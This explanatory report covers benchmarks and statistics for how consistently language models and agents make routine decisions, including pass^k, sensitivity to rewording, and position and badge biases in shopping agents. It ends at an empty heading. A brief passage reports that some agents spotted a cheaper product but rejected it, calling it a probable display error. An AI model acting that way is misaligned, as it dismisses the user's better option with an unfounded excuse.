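# How reliably language models make routine decisions

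## Routine decisions and the measures of reliability

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to produce an answer piece by piece, usually with some randomness. Companies build assistants on these models for customer service, office work and personal errands. Much of this work consists of routine decisions, the small everyday choices that a competent adult makes without special training. Researchers who study these decisions want to know whether an assistant chooses correctly and whether it does so every time, and they can't tell either from a high score on a difficult exam.

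Suppose a user types, "Find me a dentist's appointment next week that fits my calendar." The assistant has to work out which dentist the user means and whether to check the work calendar or the family calendar. It has to judge whether a lunch marked "tentative" blocks the hour, how long the visit will last, and whether the user can get across town from a meeting that ends ten minutes before the appointment. It also has to decide whether to book at once or ask first. It should book only one slot and leave the rest of the calendar unchanged. None of these decisions takes expertise, but a single wrong one can make the whole task fail.

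Test designers write requests of the same kind. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated airline passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's rules forbid the change, so the assistant has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook instead. In one of the benchmark's shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per order. She prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both sums. For a plain refund, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) requires the assistant to find the right order and item, check that the item qualifies, ask for any missing confirmation, and change only that record.

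An assistant that does such things is an agent, a language model that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal. The software around the model that lets it read files, call tools and act is the harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. A score depends on both the model and the harness. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 software repairs in two harnesses, and it solved about 64% of them in one and 35% in the other. Testers also use their own software, the evaluation harness, which gives the agent its task, runs the checks and produces the score (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026).

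A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Most benchmarks consist of narrow tasks, which are well-specified problems with a clear way to check the answer. Even an errand becomes fairly narrow once someone turns it into a test. Yao and colleagues rewrote each customer's instructions until only one final state of the shop's database could be correct. They had to specify the preferred payment method, for instance, because the simulated customer might otherwise name a different card each time. This makes the scoring fair, but it also removes some of the vagueness that an assistant has to cope with in ordinary use.

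### Two gaps

People who complain that an assistant can pass a bar exam but cannot be trusted with a diary are mixing up two shortfalls. The consistency gap is the difference between what a system can do at least once and what it does every time. The transfer gap is the difference between a system's score on narrow tasks and its performance in the wider job or situation that people take the score to represent.

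Either gap can exist without the other. An agent might pass every task in a benchmark on every run and still make mistakes in a real inbox full of half-finished threads. Another might succeed nine times in ten both on the benchmark and in real use. The benchmark then predicts real performance well, but the user still cannot rely on the agent to get any particular booking right.

Repeating a benchmark helps only with the consistency gap. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that more attempts "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". They imagine an agent that succeeds on one task 20% of the time and on another 80% of the time. If the first task makes up three quarters of the work, the agent succeeds 35% of the time overall. If it makes up only one quarter, the agent succeeds 65% of the time, though it is no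 better at either task. Success rates also differ between kinds of task in real tests. In the tests by Li and colleagues, which cover 507 business requests, Claude Opus 5 completed about 81% of runs on the retail tasks and 50% on the travel and hotel bookings, so the retail figure would overstate its success on bookings by about 30 points.

The scoring rule can also create a transfer gap. Li and colleagues compared the final state of each database with the correct state, then examined about 80,000 failed runs from 12 models. In about 81% of them, the agent had changed the records and finished with an ordinary closing message. Anyone grading by that message would have passed most of these runs. Database checks also miss some failures. Yao and colleagues concede that their scoring can pass an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the shop's policy requires.

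### Consistent and wrong, usually right and inconsistent

Consistency has no value on its own, since an assistant that misreads the time zone of every calendar entry will book the wrong hour every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in web applications, includes an expense-reimbursement task that several models attempted three times each. Doubao scored 0.10 on all three runs. Qwen scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its last, even though the testers reset the software to the same starting state each time. Judged by its best run, Qwen tied with Opus at 0.80.

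A measure of consistency therefore needs a measure of success beside it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency as one of four parts of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety. It scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds gets 1, and so does an agent that always fails. The score is 0.64 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.5. The formula is meant to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so a high score does not show that an agent performs well.

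The two kinds of failure also call for different precautions. If a model consistently fails at a particular task, the user usually finds out on the first trial and can stop delegating that task. If it fails only occasionally, the user may well not notice, even after a demonstration and a week of careful checking.

Identical requests lead to different results partly because the model picks its words with some randomness. Engineers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but Bjarnason and colleagues still saw scores vary. They attribute the variation to rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers process requests in batches, among other things. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. After that, each agent was working from a slightly different history, and small differences could grow into different plans.

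### Counting successes

Researchers mostly report three measures, all based on repeated runs. A run is one attempt by a system at one task.

- pass@1 is the share of single runs that succeed.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs at the same task succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k runs at the same task succeed.

The consistency gap is pass@k minus pass^k. It needs to be reported with its k, because it is zero at k = 1 and never shrinks as k rises.

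To estimate these chances, testers run a task n times and count c successes. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, taking it as zero when b is larger than a. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

Both formulas are based on drawing k of the n recorded runs at random. Of the C(n,k) possible draws, C(c,k) contain only successes and C(n−c,k) contain only failures. For a whole benchmark, testers calculate the figure for each task and average the results.

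An agent that books the appointment correctly in nine runs out of ten has a pass@1 of 0.90. There are C(10,4) = 210 ways to pick four of the ten runs, and C(9,4) = 126 of them avoid the one failure, so pass^4 = 126/210 = 0.60. Every set of four includes at least one success, so pass@4 = 1. The consistency gap at k = 4 is therefore 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, even though most people would describe the agent as right 90% of the time.

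Code generation researchers were the first to adopt pass@k, and the estimator above comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The measure suits that field because a programmer with good automatic tests can generate several programs and keep one that works. Errands seldom allow this, because the first attempt at the dentist's appointment may already have booked something before the second begins. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for customer service, where the agent must get the same request right for one customer after another.

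The shortcut of raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average, as Milletarì and Kundu show. For nine successes in ten runs and k = 4, it gives 0.9⁴ = 0.66 instead of 0.60. The matching shortcut for pass@k understates it. Another mistake is to treat the individual checks inside one run as separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) works through this mistake with two programs, each run only once. The one that passes four of its ten checks appears to have a pass@5 of 0.98, and the one that passes two of five appears to have a perfect score.

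### The same average, different failures

Two agents with the same pass@1 can be very different to use. The table shows three ways an agent could succeed 90% of the time.

| Pattern of success | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 | Consistency gap at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds 90% of the time | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Half the tasks always succeed, half succeed 80% of the time | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
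| Nine tasks in ten always succeed, one in ten never does | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

These figures apply to a user who repeats the same errand. If a user instead sends eight different errands, drawn at random from the whole mix, the chance that all eight succeed is 43% under all three patterns, because it depends only on the average success rate. A high pass^k is therefore most useful to people who repeat the same request.

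Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of their 507 tasks, and two of the models had similar pass@1 but very different pass^20. GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.3% and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, had 57.4%, a difference well inside the margin of error. Their pass^20 figures were 46.9% and 17.6%. Astra completed 231 tasks on all 20 runs and 147 on none, so a manager could predict the result for about three quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 68 tasks every time and failed only 31 every time. It completed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, against 71% for Astra. Kimi-K3 might well be the better choice if there is an easy, dependable way to check each result before it takes effect. Otherwise, Astra looks safer on the tasks it can do, though there are more tasks it cannot do at all.

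Li and colleagues calculated pass^20 with the shortcut because the standard formula gives zero to any task that fails even once in 20 runs. The standard formula puts Astra at 45.6% and Kimi-K3 at 13.4%, so the contrast remains. The simulated customers also phrased their replies a little differently from run to run, so the scores partly reflect robustness, the ability to give the same quality of result when irrelevant details change.

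Researchers at Princeton University also report a consistency gap, a substantial difference between pass@k and pass^k, for every model they tested. Training can narrow the gap, at least on one set of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after extra training on separate business requests of the same type. Its pass@1 rose from about 52% to 61%. The chance of at least one success in five or 20 tries hardly changed, but the estimates of repeated success rose. The training apparently made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve, but did little to widen the range of tasks it could solve. Milletarì and Kundu also helped build the benchmark, so this is not an independent check.

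### How far to trust the estimates

With few runs, all of these numbers are rough. For the agent with nine successes in ten, the variance formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive gives pass^4 a standard error of about 0.28, nearly half the estimate of 0.60. The estimates get rougher as k approaches n. *AgentWorld* (2026) describes an agent with eight successes in ten and a pass^8 of 2.2%, and treats that as the chance that eight users in a row are all well served. An agent that truly succeeded 80% of the time would serve all eight about 17% of the time. From ten runs, the formula for pass^8 can only return 0 at seven successes or fewer, 0.02 at eight, 0.20 at nine and 1 at ten, so the result of a single run can move the estimate from 0.20 to 1.

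Averaging over many tasks makes scores steadier, but less than people often assume. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 software repairs, and an agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from one pass to another. By their calculation, which *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites, a tester needs about nine runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. The models in that experiment were modest by the standards of late 2026, but a published two-point improvement from a single run still deserves suspicion.

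Repeating the same tasks also leaves open how the agent would do on others. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of doubt. For M tasks with n runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

v/M + q/(nM)

where v measures how much the true success rates differ from task to task, and q is the average of p(1−p), the randomness within a task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error came to 0.073. Treating all 400 runs as if they were separate tasks gave 0.025, which would make the result look about three times as precise as it was. The formula also assumes that somebody drew the tasks at random from the work in question, and benchmark designers rarely do.

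### Kinds of evidence

No single design measures both gaps well. Simulated errands, for example, can be scored exactly, but Li and colleagues told their simulated customers to stay patient and keep to one goal, while real customers misremember order numbers and change their minds.

| Kind of study | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same simple question, many times | How often a model errs or changes its answer where the answer is known | Whether it acts well with tools and messy records |
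| Everyday choices with no single right answer | Which irrelevant details sway the choice | Whether the choice suited the person |
| Simulated errands | Whether the final records were correct, including unwanted changes | Behaviour with real people and real accounts |
| Repeated runs of one agent | The size of the consistency gap on those tasks | The transfer gap |
| Reports from real use | That certain failures happen, and what they cost | How common they are, since uneventful successes go unrecorded |
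| Comparisons with professionals | The transfer gap in a particular occupation | Errands outside that occupation |
| Mathematical models | What follows from an assumed error rate | Whether the assumptions fit actual agents |

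## Tests that ask simple questions many times

The simplest way to measure the consistency gap is to repeatedly ask a model a question that almost any adult can answer. The model doesn't have to read a calendar or change a database, so neither the harness nor a confusing record can explain a wrong answer.

In 2024 Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues tested much older models on short family puzzles, such as how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has three brothers and two sisters. The answer is three, because Alice counts too. Leading models of the day often got it wrong, and their success rates varied widely when the researchers changed only the numbers. When a model scores 95% on an easy benchmark, people tend to attribute the missing points to mistakes in the answer key. Early in 2025 Joshua Vendrow and colleagues therefore removed the mislabelled and ambiguous questions from fifteen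 popular benchmarks, so that a reliable model could score 100%. Even after this, models made mistakes on word problems written for schoolchildren. Companies have since replaced all of those models, and newer ones may well have learned the published puzzles, so testers in 2026 had to look for new questions.

### The car-wash question

Early in 2026 a new question spread online. Someone wants to wash a car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and the model has to say whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

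Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, asked 53 models the question for Opper, which sells access to models through a single gateway. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning. Eleven chose "drive", the right answer. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 gave mixed answers, and 33 never chose "drive". Six models had been right the first time but were not right in all ten repeats. Of these, GLM-5 and Grok-4-1 Reasoning were right eight times, GPT-5 seven, Kimi K2.5 five, Sonar Pro four and Sonar none.

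Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition, but by his tallies the average hardly changed, from 11 right answers in 53 (21%) the first time to 106 in 530 (20%) with repetition. Repetition did change which models a buyer might trust. Even ten right answers in a row are weak evidence that a model is reliable, since a model that is right 90% of the time will get ten in a row about 35% of the time.

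The wrong answers were nearly all alike. The models wrote that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel, which would be good advice for someone who didn't need to bring a car. In the raw answers that Opper published, one model gives this argument in slightly different words all ten times and always concludes that the user should walk. Sonar answered correctly the first time, but for reasons unrelated to where the car was. It wrote that walking burns calories, that growing the food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving is therefore cleaner. In all ten repeats it produced much the same essay but concluded that the user should walk.

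Opper also tested whether people fail the question. Through the polling company Rapidata, it asked 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose to drive. Wunderlich remarks that GPT-5, which was right seven times in ten, was about as reliable as the average person. The two figures measure different things, though, because GPT-5 was asked repeatedly and each person only once. The poll can't show whether everyone would answer inconsistently or whether seven people in ten would always be right and the rest always wrong. Some of the 28.5% may also have pressed a button without reading carefully. Even so, 71.5% is surprisingly low for a question that is supposed to be obvious.

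Performance on a single question is weak evidence of a model's general ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, got a perfect score on this one, while Claude Opus 4.5 got zero. Retesting with current models would not add much evidence either, because the question and its answer have been widely available online for most of a year.

### When most of the right answers are the same

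Researchers at Washington State University collected 719 research hypotheses and asked GPT-5 mini ten times whether the research had supported each one. The model was right 80% of the time, and right all ten times on 72.9% of the hypotheses. If it had had an 80% chance of being right each time on every hypothesis, it would have got all ten right on only about 11% of them. Its errors were therefore concentrated on particular hypotheses, which it got wrong repeatedly.

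Those were mostly the hypotheses that the research had not supported. GPT-5 mini recognised only 16.4% of them, which makes the 80% much less impressive. Let s be the share of hypotheses that were supported, and t the share of those that the model recognised. If the percentages describe the same set of answers, then

0.80 = s·t + (1 − s) × 0.164

Even if the model recognised every supported hypothesis (t = 1), the share of hypotheses that were supported, s, would have to be at least 0.76. Answering "supported" every time would then be perfectly consistent and at least 76% accurate. It would also have been more accurate than GPT-5 mini if the model missed more than about 4% of the supported hypotheses.

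The study used free models that were well behind the best ones by late 2026, so its percentages don't show how well current systems perform. The problem with its scoring still applies to routine decisions. Most proposed meetings don't clash, so an assistant that always reports "no clash" would get a high score without ever catching a clash, which is its only purpose. Testers need a separate score for the meetings that clash.

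### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 elementary questions. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. To build the benchmark, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026, *Humanity's First Exam*) started from widely shared social-media posts about silly mistakes by new models, worked out which separate skills the mistakes involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. In one published example, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

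*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 136 families of four questions each. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. Models answered every question six times, with no system prompt, web search or code.

The main score is family pass^4, which extends the pass^k measure from repeats of one question to a whole family. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly four times, for 16 correct answers. A tester who collects six answers per question can estimate this score with the usual pass^k formula, which gives a question 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. Multiplying the values for the four questions gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct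 when four are drawn at random from each question's six. A family with one mistake in its 24 answers scores 1/3. With two mistakes, it scores 1/9 if they fall on different questions and 1/15 if they fall on the same one.

Models score noticeably lower under this rule than on single answers. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of single answers right and solved every family at least once (family pass@4), but their family pass^4 ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, gives the average as 85.6%, which looks like a mistake. The table shows the press figures for the three leading models. Its last column shows the calculated score each would have got if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

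| Model | Single answers correct | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if mistakes fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |

All three did far better than they would have if their mistakes were random, so their errors must cluster in a few families, much as GPT-6 Astra's did in Li and colleagues' business tasks.

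Scores fall quickly further down the ranking. Faisal reports 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which he calls Google's flagship, 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model. Kelly and colleagues plot 12 of the models, including the weakest, and each solved at least 98.5% of the families at least once. Hardly any of their failures therefore came from questions they could never get right. Small differences in rank mean little. The 1.1-point gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon amounts to one and a half families out of 136.

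#### How simple the questions are

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They did this screening in May and June 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but because it removed questions that all five models got right on every try, a score of 92.4% doesn't show how often a model fails on ordinary simple questions.

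The screening also makes claims about progress harder to assess. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress by leading models over the previous six months. Some of that progress is surely real, given how well the best models now do. But some questions were included because a model happened to do badly on them during screening, and even the same model would tend to do better on those the next time.

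People did worse on this benchmark than its name suggests. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly for it to be included, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, as Faisal reports. The best models got 96% to 98%. The raters' average means that on more than a third of the questions, one of the four was wrong. If these mistakes fell at random, people would get all 16 answers in a family right only about a fifth of the time. The mistakes probably aren't random, and someone who miscounts mugs can usually see the error on a second look. Still, the published comparison required models to be right 16 times and people only once, so it can't show that people are more consistent.

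#### Sight and extra reasoning

Most of the remaining errors are visual. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas gives a finer breakdown, in which the model misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Visual errors dominate partly because 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, but models also had at least twice the error rate on image prompts as on text prompts. Only three of the 136 families test basic arithmetic, on which models were still making mistakes in early 2025.

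Many models can write out more reasoning before they answer a question. Kelly and colleagues found that this helped a good deal with text and with problems that involve manipulating symbols by rule, but far less with visual perception. This is probably because the reasoning starts from what the model has already picked up from the image. If the model has registered only five of six mugs, for example, more reasoning will not correct the mistake.

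A test from outside Google found a similar source of errors. The Russian news report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) describes a benchmark by Scale Labs and a start-up, Elorian, with 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether a car will fit between two parked cars. People scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The testers examined more than 8,500 wrong answers and traced 94% of them to things the model had missed and about 5% to faulty logic. Longer reasoning did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Cropping the image to the relevant part made little difference. Some of these questions, such as who in a room holds unspoken authority, are much subtler than counting mugs, so the low scores can't be compared with DeepMind's, and the two tests' agreement about where errors come from is more informative.

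The visual errors may matter little for an assistant that works mostly with text, such as email and calendar entries, but they matter a great deal for one that reads photographed receipts or navigates websites visually.

#### The maker's own models

Google wrote the questions and picked the models for the screening. It runs the leaderboard on Kaggle, a platform it owns, and enters its own models in the ranking. It also keeps 432 of the 544 prompts private, which is a reasonable way to guard against companies training on the answers but leaves outsiders only 112 to check.

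The results don't seem to favour Google. OpenAI's models took the top two places, and Gemini 4 Carbon came well below them. The screening may even have worked slightly against Google, because the five models used for it included two from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. This gave a question that only Gemini models got wrong two chances to be included, compared with one for a question that only GPT models got wrong. A test by an independent group with its own private questions would be better evidence than either of these points. For now, Google is asking the public for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and has offered $50,000 in prizes, which Rojas says are merchandise rather than cash.

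### Rewording and resampling

Family pass^4 requires a model to succeed on both repeats and variants of a question, so you can't tell from a low score whether run-to-run variation or wording caused the failures. A user can detect run-to-run variation by asking again in the same words and comparing the answers. But when the answer depends on the wording, the same question may fail every time, and users will see the right answer only if they phrase it differently.

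In July 2026, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues at the University of Maryland reported in *Same Question, Different Answers* that 13 models often changed their answers when a question was rephrased without a change of meaning, even when they had answered the original correctly. A wrong answer to one phrasing could, however, be a chance error that would also have appeared if the original question had been repeated. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) aimed to separate the effect of rephrasing from chance.

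The paper defines a question's accessibility as the chance that a model correctly answers a randomly chosen one of its equivalent wordings. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" are two wordings of one question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the alternatives, a filter removed any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, and two other models checked that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with those checks on 97% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed.

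In the controlled experiment, four models answered about 400 questions from three benchmarks. Each question had seven wordings, and the models answered each wording five times at the same temperature. This let the researchers compare how often correctness changed between two answers to the same wording with how often it changed between answers to two different wordings.

A little algebra shows what the comparison measures. Write p for the chance of a right answer under one wording and r for the chance under another. Two answers to a single wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), or 2r(1 − r) for the other wording. An answer to each disagrees with probability p(1 − r) + r(1 − p). Take the average of the two single-wording figures away from this, and what remains is

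(p − r)²

If wording makes no difference, p equals r. Apart from sampling error, answers to different wordings will always disagree at least as often as answers to repeats of the same wording, so the meaningful result is how much more often they disagree.

The excess was statistically clear in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. By the formula, the chances of success under two wordings differed by about 33 percentage points (root mean square). The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, a factual quiz. It got only about 1% of the questions right, so there were almost no right answers that a change in wording could turn wrong.

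Rewording also changes what repeated tests show. If a model always gets a question right in half its wordings and always gets it wrong in the other half, a tester who picks one wording at random and asks it five times has a 50% chance of seeing five successes and a 50% chance of seeing five failures. A tester who picks a wording at random each time has a 97% chance of at least one success but only a 3% chance of five. The measured effects were smaller but went in the same direction. Compared with repeating one wording five times, using five wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A pass^k figure from identical prompts is therefore too optimistic for people who word their question differently each time.

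The effect is large enough to change which model looks better. In their main study of more than twenty models, Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs with average success rates within two points of each other. In about half of these pairs, one model was more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings, while the other was more likely to succeed on all five. In one such pair, tested on calling software tools, GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points more likely than the tiny Qwen-3 1.7B to succeed on all five wordings but 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one.

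Extra reasoning also had mixed effects here. When the researchers switched on the reasoning mode of six Qwen3 models, accuracy on school-level maths problems rose, and the share of problems the models got right in every wording rose faster. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on average and the share right in every wording fell by 10.9 points. Extra reasoning seems to make models more consistent on problems that can be worked out and less consistent on questions that depend on recall.

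The annotators disagreed with the checks on 2% to 3% of pairs. If rewording changed a question's meaning, a different answer isn't an error. This could explain some of the smaller differences, but hardly a gap of ten points. The true effect of wording is probably larger than measured, because a model wrote the alternative wordings, while real users leave things out, misspell names and add irrelevant details.

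The age of the models is a more serious limit. The four in the controlled experiment were GPT-4.1-Mini, GPT-4o, Qwen-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B, all old or small by late 2026. Stronger models may vary much less when given the same request again. In an experiment in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, three models attempted 45 tasks ten times each. On the tasks with a yes-or-no result, GPT-6 Astra's chance of succeeding at least once was close to its chance of succeeding every time. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, those two chances were far apart by the fifth attempt. Astra was less steady when it had to give a range of values. Each task stayed the same across its ten attempts, so the experiment does not show whether Astra is as steady when someone rephrases the request.

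### Context, tools and consequences

All of these tests ask a question with no surrounding context, which makes the results easy to interpret but hard to apply to an assistant in real use. There, the model also sees earlier messages, stored preferences and the user's files. This context can help, and Wunderlich argues that suitable examples and background would fix many failures like the car-wash one, though Opper sells software for supplying them. Extra context can also make the relevant fact harder for the model to find.

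Tools, too, can both prevent errors and cause them. A model that can run a short program doesn't need to count letters or add up a bill unaided. Kelly and colleagues excluded tools, including code, from Humanity's First Exam so that the scores would reflect the model alone. But an assistant with tools can also open the wrong file or send a correct answer to the wrong person, and a test made of questions can't detect those errors.

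The scoring also treats every mistake as equal. A model loses one mark for miscounting the mugs, and would lose the same for misreading the amount on an invoice, even if it was about to pay it. A forced choice between "walk" and "drive" gives no credit for asking where the car is, though a clarifying question would often be the best response from an assistant with access to someone's bank account. All of these tests also need an answer key, which rules out many everyday requests that have more than one good answer. For example, a model might recommend one kettle on Monday and another on Tuesday, and both could be good choices.

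## Experiments on everyday choices with no single right answer

When two kettles are both good choices, a tester cannot mark either answer wrong. The tester can still show a model the same pair many times, change something that should not matter, such as which kettle is listed first, and count how often the model's choice changes.

Researchers have to decide which details should not affect a model's choice, and this is easier for order than for wording. The order of two kettles on a page gives no information about the kettles, unless the shop ranks its products by quality. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests a change in wording by adding a sentence to personal dilemmas in which the narrator reports that friends agree with them, without changing the events. A careful adviser might treat the friends' opinion as weak evidence, so a changed verdict would not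 always be a mistake.

### The flip rate

Let a be the chance that a model picks kettle A when A comes first, and b the chance that it picks A when A comes second. If the tester runs each order once, the two choices differ with probability

flip rate = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Suppose the model picks A in 18 of 20 runs with A first and in 6 of 20 with A second. Then a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and the flip rate is 0.66. Some of these flips would happen even if the order never changed. Two runs with A first differ 18% of the time and two runs with A second differ 42% of the time, which averages 0.30. The remaining 0.36 comes from the order and equals (a − b)², the same expression that separated the effect of rewording from chance on questions with a right answer. The difference a − b, here 60 percentage points, is the order gap. A positive gap means that the model picks an option more often when it comes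 first.

A model's overall rate of picking A can hide the effect of option order. If the tester uses each order equally often, a model that always takes the first option picks A half the time, and so does a model that chooses at random. Swapping the order changes the first model's choice every time (a flip rate of 1) and the random model's choice half the time (a flip rate of 0.5). Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) warn in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that a strong preference for the first option can therefore look like indifference.

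### Position, badges and price in a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to study how AI agents choose between products. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products of one type, anything from toothpaste to washing machines, in two rows of four, and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. For each new page, the researchers shuffled the positions, changed the prices, ratings and review counts, and attached badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

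The researchers then fitted a standard model of consumer choice, in which every feature adds to or subtracts from a product's score. If a feature adds β to the score of a product that previously had a chance π of selection, the new chance is

π′ = πe^β / (1 − π + πe^β)

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score, so a product that had a 10% chance of being chosen would have a 24.3% chance. The score falls by 1.623 for each unit of the logarithm of price, so a seller who gains the badge could multiply the price by e^(1.06/1.623) = 1.92 and sell as often as before. The table shows the price increase or cut that would offset each change.

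| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
| Gain an "Overall Pick" badge | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Gain 0.1 of a star in rating | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Double the number of reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| Gain a "Sponsored" badge | −8% | −14% | −11% |

The largest figures are extrapolations, because most of the random price changes were within about a third of the original price. Ratings and reviews are useful to a shopper, and a badge may be too, so a strong response to them need not be a fault. A strong response to position is harder to justify. By these estimates, if all eight products were otherwise equally attractive, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose from the top row about 77% of the time, GPT-4.1 about 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 59%.

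Telling the agents to ignore position had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but it reduced Gemini's preference for the top row by about a third. The agents still favoured certain positions when they received the products as a plain text list instead of seeing a page. Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, and Gemini favoured the third.

Newer models were much better at choosing a product that was clearly best. When eight items were identical except that one was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose the cheaper one 64% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 0.5% of the time. Some models noticed a better offer but rejected it, explaining that it was probably a display error. A product's position still influenced the newer models on ordinary pages, where no product was best in every respect.

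### People and agents with the same products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people, which Allouah and colleagues did not do. The researchers showed 17 models and 30 paid volunteers the same 50 pairs of products. Each model acted as an agent and viewed the two products in separate browser tabs. In some trials, the researchers added a line of text to one product, such as "This product is a best seller!" For the volunteers, being seen first raised a product's chance of being chosen by 4 percentage points, a higher rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and the added text by 9.9. For the agents, the largest of these effects was more than 90 points.

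Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents are far more susceptible than people, often by a factor of three to ten or more. This conclusion is fair for order but less so for price. If all an agent knows about the user is that they want a good product, it should usually take the cheaper of two similar ones, so a large response to price may be what the user wants.

Like the car-wash poll, the study collected only one human answer to each set-up, so it can't show how consistent any one person is. If half of the volunteers always chose the first product and half always chose the second, the average order effect would be zero even though each had a flip rate of 1. Careless clicking would also have made all the human effects look smaller. Still, the results show that the average shopper's choices are less predictable from page order than those of many of these agents.

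### Order effects in later models

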